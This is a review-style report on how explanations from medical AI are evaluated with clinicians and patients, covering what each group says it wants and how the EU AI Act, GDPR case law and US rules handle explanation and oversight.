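Studies meant to measure the same thing are hard to compare. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* covers 82 studies and reports that most assess understanding, trust and performance, but that researchers have not agreed on definitions or measures. Many healthcare papers do not test the explanation with users at all. Of the 274 that the review team examined in detail, it excluded 84 for having no user study and 39 for not evaluating the explanation.

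The team also excluded 19 studies in which people had simulated the AI. This keeps the review close to what real systems can do but leaves out a useful type of experiment. Researchers who write the advice themselves can choose which cases it gets wrong, instead of having to accept whatever errors a real model makes.

### Why the results differ

The form of an explanation matters mainly because it determines what a clinician can check. A radiologist can look for a liver mass mentioned in a written rationale, but if a saliency map just highlights the liver, she has to guess what the model detected there. This could explain why written rationales did better than saliency maps, although the studies also differ in participants, cases and model accuracy. Even if the clinician confirms that a finding is present, it may not support the diagnosis.

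Checking an explanation also takes expertise. In the melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) tended to gain more from the explanations, though the correlation was weak (0.2, interval 0.02 to 0.37). Those who rarely performed dermoscopy were the most accurate group when shown only the AI's diagnosis, and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. They may have found it hard to judge whether the named features were present. In the brain-scan trial, novices were especially likely to rate annotated predictions as more useful, so it is risky to choose a display for beginners based on their preferences. In the GPT-4 trial, more and less experienced radiologists benefited similarly from step-by-step rationales, but all of them were specialists.

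The share of wrong AI advice varied across the experiments from none to half. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the advice was correct. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes clinicians agree with it more often raises their accuracy, even a meaningless explanation. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could impair performance and recommend testing its effect.

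In the respiratory failure study, half of the AI cases came from the biased model, and its harm was much larger than the standard model's benefit. The estimates imply that a hospital would lose accuracy overall if more than about 20% of its AI predictions were as biased as that model's, since 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20 without explanations, or more than about 33% with explanations. Both thresholds are rough because the intervals are wide and clinicians might react differently if biased predictions were rarer.

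Researchers can also test directly whether clinicians use the content of an explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose an insulin dose alone, then with the model's dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the features and their contribution scores in the explanation without telling the clinicians, so a score could appear beside the wrong feature. If clinicians do just as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content cannot be what helps them. This design also avoids the main weakness of the GPT-4 trial, because the advice stays the same and only the explanation changes.

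### What written cases leave out

With written cases, also called vignettes, researchers know the right answer, can show the same patient to hundreds of clinicians, and can give deliberately wrong advice without harming anyone. But a vignette already contains the relevant information, while in practice a doctor has to decide what to ask, examine and test, and can discuss a difficult patient with colleagues. *Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, acknowledges that a web-based experiment cannot fully reproduce such conversations or the risk of a real decision.

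These experiments usually use few cases. That study used eight, so that enough physicians would finish it, and the GPT-4 trial used 20. One unusual case can therefore change the result, particularly for wrong advice. Clinicians also have little time to learn when a system fails. *Do as AI say* proposes that physicians train on test cases selected to show the system's strengths and weaknesses before they use it. A single session of vignettes cannot show whether the effects of such training last, or whether doctors stop reading explanations after the first few hundred patients.

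The experiments also lack time pressure and distraction, which could change the results in either direction. A busy doctor may skip a rationale of about 190 words, the average length in the GPT-4 trial. But a doctor responsible for a real patient may check the advice more carefully than a volunteer answering an online survey.

Simulation comes closer to practice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They examined a mannequin and reviewed the patient's data, and an experimenter playing the nurse asked them to prescribe fluids and blood-pressure drugs for the next hour. Some of the AI recommendations were unsafe. Eye tracking recorded where the physicians looked, so the researchers did not have to rely on the physicians' memory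 of whether they had read an explanation. But the physicians knew they were in an experiment and that a wrong dose would not harm a patient.

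## What clinicians and patients say they need

Clinicians often say in surveys that medical AI should explain its results. In interviews, they more specifically want to know which findings led to an alert, when the model is likely to be wrong, how certain it is and what they should do next. Patients also like the idea of explanations, but members of the public mostly preferred a more accurate system without them when explanations meant lower accuracy.

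### Ten clinicians and an unexpected alarm

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from an emergency department. Half were still in specialist training. The researchers asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine that a model warned of an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they were not worried about, and the emergency clinicians to imagine that it ranked a patient who looked well as high-risk. They then asked how the clinicians would check the warning and what they would want to know about the system.

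The clinicians wanted explanations mainly to justify their own decisions, for instance to patients and colleagues. All of them asked for the clinical features behind a prediction and wanted these to agree with current medical evidence. One junior clinician would still use an unexplained prediction but would give it less weight.

Feature scores only partly meet this request. Intensive care clinicians wanted to see what had changed in the patient, but a list of SHAP scores with blood pressure at the top may not show whether the pressure has been low since admission or fell ten minutes ago. The list may also include facts that make no difference to treatment. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of age, which may matter a lot to the prediction but is not useful to show if staff would treat a patient of any age the same way.

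The clinicians also wanted to know when the model might fail, for example because it lacked part of the patient's history. They did not expect perfect predictions and would accept a less accurate model if they knew why its accuracy was limited. Feature attribution cannot reveal missing information, because it scores only the inputs that the model has. If a child's heart defect appears only in a scanned letter that the software cannot read, a list of the parts of the record that the model used would show that the letter was left out.

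Many of the clinicians worried about alarm fatigue, the annoyance that builds up when software keeps interrupting. They regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation and suggested the system could report a result only when it was very certain. For long-term use, all ten cared most about whether the tool continued to be right about their own patients. But such experience can mislead. In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians saw the outcomes of 60 patients and still believed in meaningless AI labels.

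Few of the requests concerned the algorithm itself. One senior intensive-care clinician wanted to know the equation and its weights, but added that too much detail would not help. A senior emergency clinician said staff would be nervous if the model's output contradicted the current protocol and nobody knew why.

The researchers interviewed only ten people, so the study cannot show how common these requests are. They also chose clinicians who already knew about machine learning in medicine, and asked them about hypothetical tools. The requests are still useful to developers because they are concrete enough to build and test.

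### Urgency, specialty and experience

An explanation that helps when there is time to make a diagnosis can hinder clinicians in an emergency. The Toronto clinicians thought similar past cases could be useful when a model suggests a diagnosis, but they did not want to review them in intensive care or the emergency department. Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals would also only add to the mental load in intensive care when there is very little time to act. Emergency clinicians mainly expected a risk score to help them allocate resources, so they wanted its explanation to support that decision.

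Some clinicians wanted to know what treatment similar patients had received and how it had turned out. A display that shows the nearest images and their diagnoses doesn't include this information. These clinicians also warned that two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes, so the software needs a definition of similarity that suits the decision.

Pathologists have more time per case, and their questions concern the tool as a whole. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2025) reports interviews with clinicians who generally welcomed AI tools but worried about how these would fit into their work and affect their relations with patients. It also describes an earlier study by Cai and colleagues, in which pathologists wanted to know what data a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer had learned from and how conservative or liberal its decisions were. A developer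 could answer both questions in a manual rather than for each patient. The answers would also help with individual slides, because a pathologist who knows that a tool calls cancer readily can be more sceptical of a borderline positive.

The difficulty of the decision also matters. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse from a children's service saw less need for a complex explanation when software suggests a bed for a patient than when the task is to diagnose a pneumonia that might be mistaken for chronic lung disease. Seven participants expected explanations to prompt safety checks and to relieve them when they had too much information to process.

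A senior nurse in the same study thought that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff because they are still learning. But in the melanoma experiment described earlier, clinicians who rarely performed dermoscopy lost the most accuracy when explanations were added to the diagnosis, so the people who most want explanations may be the least able to judge them.

### Reasons when the clinician disagrees

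In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician said she would open an explanation if the software's risk level differed from her own impression, but probably not if they matched. The study concludes that explanations help clinicians keep control of the decision, since they matter most when the software's assessment conflicts with the clinician's.

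Showing reasons only on request would save time, but it would miss the cases in which the clinician and the model make the same mistake. Suppose the clinician is right about 80% of patients and the model about 85%, each patient is either high-risk or low-risk, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree about 71% of patients, including the 3% (30 in every 1,000) about whom both are wrong. Because the model agrees with the clinician about those patients, she will not open an explanation for any of them. The number would be higher if the same patients were difficult for both.

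The calculation also assumes that she forms her own opinion before seeing the model's risk level. If it is already on the screen when she opens the record, she may agree with it too quickly to notice any conflict.

### Different answers from clinicians and AI experts

The people who build an AI system may supply information that its users did not ask for. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about AI-based clinical decision support. The AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures, whereas the clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output in their existing work. The clinicians' needs also varied with their role and the clinical situation.

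Developers prioritized performance figures, while clinicians valued new insights that suited the context. By the clinicians' standard, a very accurate warning about a patient everyone already knows is dying is worth little. Clinicians also tried the systems out to learn how they behaved, and so developed practical expertise of their own.

Mingels and Penders reanalysed existing interviews. They first sorted the material using European Commission guidelines for trustworthy AI, then interpreted it using ideas from feminist and constructivist studies of science, which treat knowledge as something people produce in particular social settings. Researchers who start from that view are likely to find that needs depend on context. But the machine-learning researchers who led the Toronto interviews used no such theory, and they also found that clinicians in different settings wanted different things.

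A German survey seems to contradict the interviews. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* reports that more than 70% of the anesthesiologists and internists surveyed fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace the steps an algorithm took to reach its conclusion. However, agreeing with such a statement takes little effort, and respondents did not have to say how many minutes they would spend retracing those steps.

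The task may also explain the result, because the German survey concerned software that predicts what treatment patients would want when they can no longer say. A doctor can often check a cardiac arrest warning against what happens next, but she may never find out whether a prediction about an unconscious patient's wishes was right, so the reasoning behind it is more important.

Legal risk may be another reason clinicians ask for information. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that physicians try to anticipate errors a court could hold them liable for, and protect themselves by ordering extra tests or referring patients to specialists. A physician with this worry might want an explanation to put in the patient's record, even if it would not change her decision. This is consistent with the Toronto clinicians' interest in justifying decisions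 to others.

### What hospital patients chose in 43 countries

The largest survey of patients is Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. Between February and November 2023, 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries filled in a questionnaire in one of 26 languages. About half were visiting radiology departments. Most (57.5%) viewed AI in medicine positively in general, although 72% said they knew little or nothing about AI.

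Patients had to choose between a system with "a high degree of accuracy" and a clearly comprehensible decision path, and one with "a higher accuracy" but a path that nobody could follow. Of those who answered, 70.2% chose the comprehensible system. The share was lowest in Asia (62.8%) and highest in South America (80.8%).

About 9% of the patients skipped this question. Even if all of them had preferred the more accurate system, 64% of the whole sample would still have preferred the comprehensible one. A more serious limitation is that local staff gave the forms to whoever was available and willing, so the results are not a reliable estimate for all patients in any country, despite the very large sample.

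Patients and clinicians may disagree about false alarms. Asked about diagnostic errors, 46.5% of patients preferred an AI system that misses almost nothing but often gives false alarms, 36.3% preferred the reverse, and the rest wanted a balance. The Toronto clinicians' idea of reporting only very certain results would reduce false alarms but also suppress some correct warnings. False alarms may bother clinicians more because a nurse can face dozens in a shift, while a patient experiences one as an extra check.

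### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury brings together members of the public for several days to hear experts, discuss a question and vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The organizers chose jurors to resemble the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to reflect the range of views on automated decisions found in a national survey.

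The jurors compared the same three systems in four situations. An expert system, with rules like MYCIN's, explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. A random forest was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. A deep-learning system was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The table shows the votes for each system. Its last column shows how many jurors considered it very or fairly important for the person affected to receive an explanation.

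| Situation | Expert system | Random forest | Deep learning | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Job recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the two medical situations, 86% and 92% of jurors voted for accuracy without an explanation. They argued that an accurate system would save lives and that a better match would waste fewer donated kidneys. One group compared the transplant to a lottery, where a winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out.

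The same jurors valued explanations in other settings, such as hiring, partly because people can learn from an explanation and improve their prospects. A rejected job applicant can use one to rewrite her application, but a stroke patient can do little with an explanation of how software recognized the stroke. Jurors also valued explanations because they help people find and correct biases in a system.

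In the transplant case, 13 jurors thought an explanation was at least fairly important, but only three voted for a system that provided one. At least ten jurors therefore wanted an explanation but were unwilling to give up accuracy for it.

### Why the survey and the juries disagree

Busch and colleagues also made people choose between accuracy and explanation, so having to choose does not by itself explain the difference. Their survey did not specify how much accuracy patients would give up. Suppose a patient would accept up to three extra errors in every 100 diagnoses in return for an explanation. Answering the survey in a waiting room, she might take "high" and "higher" accuracy to mean 94% and 95%, and choose the comprehensible system. With the same preference, she would choose accuracy if a jury offered her a choice between 80% and 95%.

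The jurors faced a much starker choice, with accuracy ranging from worse than a human expert to better than one. Van der Veer and colleagues say they set these levels to offer clear choices and that the levels did not necessarily reflect real systems. As the comparisons of readable models showed, explainability may require little or no loss of accuracy when the data are laboratory values and diagnoses. Transplant matching probably depends largely on such data. The juries' verdict is therefore about what to do if explanations greatly reduce accuracy, and it does not establish that they do.

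The two studies also differ in how much their participants knew. Jurors listened to experts and questioned them for days before voting, while most of the patients knew little about AI and answered alone. Busch and colleagues labelled their comprehensible option "explainable AI", which may have made it sound like the better product. However, there were only 36 jurors, and because they discussed the question together, their votes were not independent. They also received £500 each and had a full week to consider the question, while a patient may be frightened and have no time to prepare.

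Another difference is that the juries voted on explanations for the person the decision affects. A juror could reasonably think that a stroke patient needs no explanation but that her doctor does.

### Being told, getting reasons and having someone responsible

A patient may want to know whether her doctor used AI, why the software reached its result, or who is responsible for the decision. A hospital could tell her any one of these things without the other two. For example, it could write to her that software had read her scan but give no reasons for the result, or her doctor could take full responsibility without mentioning the software.

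Many patients may not know that AI was involved. *Medical AI needs bedside manners*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times, reports that only 55% of professionals who use AI tell their patients, and that 80% of patients want clearer information about its benefits and risks. The 80% figure concerns AI in general, so it does not show that 80% want reasons for their own results.

Doctors have some incentive not to tell patients that they use AI. In a randomized online experiment with 1,762 American adults, Chen and Cui found that people trusted a physician less, and were less inclined to seek care, if the description mentioned AI assistance. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports this result and an older one by Longoni and colleagues. In the older study, 40% of people signed up for a free stress diagnosis if a human would provide it and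 26% if a computer would, although both were described as equally accurate. But *From Assistance to Autonomy* reports that experiments have also found that patients react badly when nobody discloses the use of AI.

Clinicians are unsure whether patients want explanations. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews with clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms. Most said that patients generally do not see the recording or take part in interpreting it. One said that explaining things made patients more anxious nine times out of ten. Others felt a duty to tell patients that an algorithm had contributed to a decision. They broadly agreed that patients want accurate systems and want a clinician, not a computer, to be responsible for the outcome.

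Patients say they want a doctor in charge. When Busch and colleagues asked who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate, 72.9% wanted them to work together and the physician to make the final decision. Another 6.6% wanted the physician to decide alone, and only 6.9% wanted AI to make the final decision or work alone. In *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review that covers nine studies of this question, most patients also preferred physicians who use AI as support.

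*Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 56% of 5,330 adults in an American survey were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could change them, but only 9% were if no doctor reviewed them. For medical images, comfort was almost the same whether AI decided and a doctor could override it (53%) or the doctor decided with help from AI (52%), but it fell to 13% without a doctor. People seem to care more about whether a doctor can correct the first judgment than about who makes it.

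Doctors may underestimate this openness. Only 36% of doctors in a companion survey thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI making decisions that a doctor could override. This is a reason to be cautious about studies in which clinicians speak for patients, including the electrocardiogram interviews.

### How much weight people give to responsibility

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* compared the importance of these wishes using a conjoint survey, in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features and researchers infer each feature's importance from the choices. The physician's responsibility for the decision had a weight of 46.8%, an explanation 27.3%, and the system's performance 6.6%, the fourth highest of six features.

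On the face of it, these people cared four times as much about explanations as about performance, the opposite of the juries' verdict. But the survey offered no system that performed worse than physicians, and the paper acknowledges that this probably lowered the weight of performance. Conjoint studies commonly calculate

weight of a feature = (value of its best option − value of its worst option) / sum of these differences for all features

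The weight therefore depends on which options the researchers include. In the invented example below, adding a system that performs worse than physicians raises the difference for performance from 1 to 9 and leaves the other differences unchanged.

| Feature | Difference in value | Weight | Weight after adding the worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician responsible | 7 | 47% | 30% |
| Explanation | 4 | 27% | 17% |
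| Performance | 1, then 9 | 7% | 39% |
| All other features | 3 | 20% | 13% |

Performance moves from last place to first even though respondents' preferences stay the same. The 6.6% means only that respondents did not care much how far a system outperformed physicians once it was at least as good, so it is not evidence that they would accept a poor system with a good explanation.

Patients and clinicians may also disagree about who should answer for mistakes. Patients want the physician to be responsible, but Mingels and Penders found that clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions. The clinicians also reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors when they used AI. A doctor who relies on the hospital's approval of a product may be legally responsible for a decision she has no practical way to check.

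### The British consultation

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its findings in June 2026. It collected views through polls, surveys, public discussions and an open call for evidence, which 760 people and institutions answered (MHRA, 2026). The Health Foundation, a charity, ran discussion sessions with the public, and National Voices, a coalition of health charities, helped reach groups that consultations often miss.

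Participants saw potential benefits in AI but wanted rules that set proper standards for safety and effectiveness. There was strong support for continuing to monitor products after hospitals start using them. The public also expected rigorous safety checks, transparency, accountability and human oversight. People wanted a balance between strict regulation and quick access to useful products. According to the Health Foundation's chief executive, they also understood that some uses of AI are riskier than others.

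Most of these demands concern the institutions around an AI system. Safety checks, monitoring and human oversight do not require a reason for each prediction, though a reason may help the person overseeing the system. "Transparency" could mean telling patients that AI is in use, publishing test results or explaining an individual result, so general support for transparency does not show which of these the public wants most.

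The call for evidence also attracted people and organizations with an interest in the subject, so its 760 responses are not a representative sample and are mainly useful for identifying concerns. The Commission's polling and the Health Foundation's sessions are better for finding out what people with no stake think. All this material was meant to inform the Commission's recommendations.

### Physicians and stand-ins for patients

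Few studies have shown the same explanations to both clinicians and patients. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes a scenario study in which physicians and people standing in for patients considered AI explanations of a diagnosis. Both groups valued causal explanations, which identify what caused something, and mechanistic explanations, which describe the process behind it. The patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were.

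One possible reason is that a counterfactual takes little medical knowledge to understand. "The result would have been different if your blood sugar had been normal" makes sense to someone who knows nothing about insulin. A physician already knows many such connections and may learn less from it. Physicians also have a practical reason to be less keen, according to the Toronto study, because they have no time to consider a hypothetical patient in an emergency.

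However, a patient is more likely than a doctor to take "if your blood sugar had been normal" as a promise that treatment will work. Software that shows counterfactuals to patients should warn them, as in the lactate example, that counterfactuals do not predict the effect of treatment. Causal and mechanistic explanations are hard to supply because most prediction models do not represent causes or mechanisms.

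The format of an explanation can matter as well as its content. Kostopoulou, Kinross and Toni (2024) tested explanations of QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk, on members of the public and on medical students who stood in for practitioners. They compared SHAP charts with explanations from a second method, which scores a feature by removing it, presented as either a chart or text. Participants tended to prefer text. Researchers who compare a SHAP chart with a written counterfactual may therefore be measuring a preference for text over charts.

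Stand-ins for patients are convenient, but their needs may differ from those of real patients. Someone who imagines having cancer can calmly compare two explanations on a screen, while someone who has just been diagnosed may mostly want to know what happens next.

### What each group asks for

| Group | What they ask for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care clinicians | What has changed in the patient, how certain the warning is, what to do next | Tonekaboni and colleagues |
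| Emergency clinicians | The findings behind a risk score, in a form that helps them allocate resources | Tonekaboni and colleagues |
| Pathologists | The tool's training data and how conservative its decisions are | *Clinicians’ Voice* |
| Dutch clinicians | How to use an output and act on it | Mingels and Penders |
| Dutch AI experts | Technical characteristics and performance figures | Mingels and Penders |
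| Hospital patients | A decision path they can follow, and a physician who makes the final decision | Busch and colleagues |
| English jurors | In medicine, the most accurate system, even without an explanation | van der Veer and colleagues |
| Participants in the UK research | Safety checks, monitoring, transparency, accountability and human oversight | MHRA |
| Stand-ins for patients | Causal and mechanistic explanations, with more liking for counterfactuals than physicians have | *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* |

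### What self-report cannot show

Asking people is the right way to find out what they value, such as whether patients want a physician to be responsible, which no accuracy test can determine. But their answers, like the causability ratings, are poor evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model, improves understanding or leads to better decisions.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians rated a box around the abnormality with a written report as the best format for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet across all formats, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Non-experts may be at even greater risk of this, since MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based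 on user expertise* attributes most of their gain in accuracy on skin diseases to deference to the AI.

People may also ask for more than they would use. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh each looked at three cases of risk in pregnancy, and in 30 of the 42 responses they preferred a combined explanation to any single method. The paper's significance test treats the responses as independent, although each clinician gave three. All 14 clinicians had less than five years of experience. It is also easy to choose a longer explanation in a study, where respondents don't have to find time to read it during ward work. A record of which explanations clinicians open on the ward, and for how long, would be better evidence of what they need there.

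## What regulators and courts require

Few of the rules on medical AI require anyone to explain an individual prediction. Most require a manufacturer to supply information about its product, or a hospital to assign a competent person to oversee its use. European law comes closest to giving patients a right to an explanation, but that right does not cover most ordinary diagnosis and treatment.

| Rule | Who owes what | To whom | Kind of demand |
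|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Manufacturer: outputs that users can interpret, and instructions | Hospital | Mostly product information |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer: a design that people can supervise | Hospital | Human oversight |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Hospital: the AI's role and the main elements of a decision | Person affected | Explanation of one decision |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever controls the data: the logic of an automated decision | Person affected | Explanation of one decision |
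| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever controls the data: human intervention and a chance to object | Person affected | Human oversight |
| US exemption for decision support | Manufacturer that wants the exemption: a basis that can be reviewed | Clinician | Explanation of recommendations, product information |
| US health-record rule | Developer of certified record software: facts about predictive tools | Users of the software | Product information |
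| US, Canadian and British principles | Manufacturer, voluntarily: relevant information about the device | Everyone who deals with it | Mostly product information |

### What manufacturers owe hospitals in the EU

The main requirements of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the EU's medical device laws, which are listed in Annex I of the Act, require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can also make a system high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Under the Act, the company that supplies a system is the "provider", and an organization that uses it, such as a hospital, is the "deployer".

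Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the system's instructions for use must cover its intended purpose, accuracy, robustness, limitations, risks, maintenance and measures for human oversight. The instructions are the same for every patient.

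The duty to make outputs interpretable could require more, but Article 13 does not name a method. One provider might add feature scores to each prediction, while another might argue that a well-tested probability and a clear manual are enough. The Act also requires outputs to be interpretable to the deployer, which is an organization. A hospital's data team may be able to interpret an output that means little to a nurse.

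Article 14 requires a design that lets people supervise the system while it is in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and decide not to follow that output. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. The Act requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). A hospital that names a junior doctor as supervisor but gives her no power to switch off a faulty alert would not meet this standard.

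### Which patients can use Article 86

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and EU or national law can restrict it.

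This explanation is more about the deployer's decision than the model's calculation. Suppose a triage system ranks a man with chest pain as less urgent and a nurse accepts the ranking. The hospital could tell him that software proposed the category, that the nurse agreed because his pulse and electrocardiogram were normal, and that he waited three hours as a result. The article does not expressly require the hospital to show how much each input contributed to the ranking.

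Medical devices are classed as high-risk under Annex I, which Article 86 does not mention. A patient whose biopsy was graded with the help of a neural network therefore has no right to an explanation under this article, though her doctor may still have a duty under national medical law to explain the diagnosis. The right does cover emergency triage, which a guide from the vendor GLACIS places in point 5(d) of Annex III. The guide adds that software for deciding which treatments an insurer covers may also be high-risk.

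RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports the Commission's draft view that emergency triage systems may also qualify as medical devices. This raises the question of whether they then lose their Annex III status. The law firm Taylor Wessing argues in *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* that nothing in the Act limits such a product to one regime, although it notes some dissent.

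The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, supports Taylor Wessing's reading. It specifies which assessment procedure providers must follow when a system falls under both annexes. That rule would be pointless if a medical device could never fall under Annex III. The rule does not mention Article 86, so a court could still disagree, but the better reading is that triage patients keep their right to an explanation when the software is also a medical device.

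### New dates and the place of medical devices

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage | Medical devices under Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13, 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, the Act's general date | Does not apply |

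Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The right is therefore formally in force, but it probably has little effect yet, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk applies only from December 2027. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems put on the market before the high-risk duties start, unless the design changes significantly afterwards.

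This exemption could last for years because, under the Omnibus, it covers a type and model of product, not just individual units. If a company lawfully sells one copy of an alert before the deadline, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the exemption would otherwise apply. Patients in a public hospital may therefore benefit from this later deadline only if the hospital counts as a public authority.

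Manufacturers had hoped for a larger change. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the device laws the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, lobbied for a single procedure under the device laws but did not get it, according to its statement *AI Act deal lands* (2026). Industrial machinery received an exemption from most of the Act, but medical devices stayed under the high-risk requirements.

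The Omnibus still allows the Commission to reduce some of those requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify cases in which the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be limited because a product law already gives equivalent protection. These include Articles 13 and 14, so the Commission could narrow a device manufacturer's duties on transparency and oversight. It could not use this power to limit the hospital's duties under Article 26 or the right in Article 86. Taylor Wessing expects lawmakers to settle how the two sets of rules fit together mainly through the coming revision of the device laws.

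### The judgment on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies whether or not a system is a medical device. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for health data and usually require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

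Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask what data an organization holds about them. When Article 22 covers a decision, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Vienna court that referred the case found that this information suggested she was creditworthy, even though the assessment had led to the refusal. A court-appointed expert recommended that Dun & Bradstreet disclose her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He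 also recommended disclosing a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It set these conditions:

- She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how.
- The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough.
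- The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. An account that gave equal weights and pointed to the opposite result could not meet that requirement. The Court also required the company to explain any difference between the two results. By the same standard, a fluent medical rationale would fail if the model had responded to something else. The Court did not say how to test faithfulness, or what an organization should do if no available method explains its model reliably.

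The Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as the earlier example that a normal lactate would have put the patient below the treatment threshold. Such a statement is faithful if it comes from running the model itself.

Most medical predictions probably fall outside this right, because a clinician makes the decision. But a clinician's sign-off may not be enough to avoid Article 22. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier judgment, SCHUFA, in which the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision because the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. If doctors accept a score almost every time, a patient could argue that the score is the real decision. Both judgments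 concerned credit, so their application to hospitals remains uncertain.

A hospital might also struggle to comply. The patient's claim is against whoever controls her data, usually the hospital, but the vendor knows how the model works. A hospital that wants to answer such requests would need a purchase contract that requires the vendor to provide that information.

### Decision support that is not a device in the US

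American law uses explanation as a condition for avoiding regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. Software qualifies if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from laboratory instruments and monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
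3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

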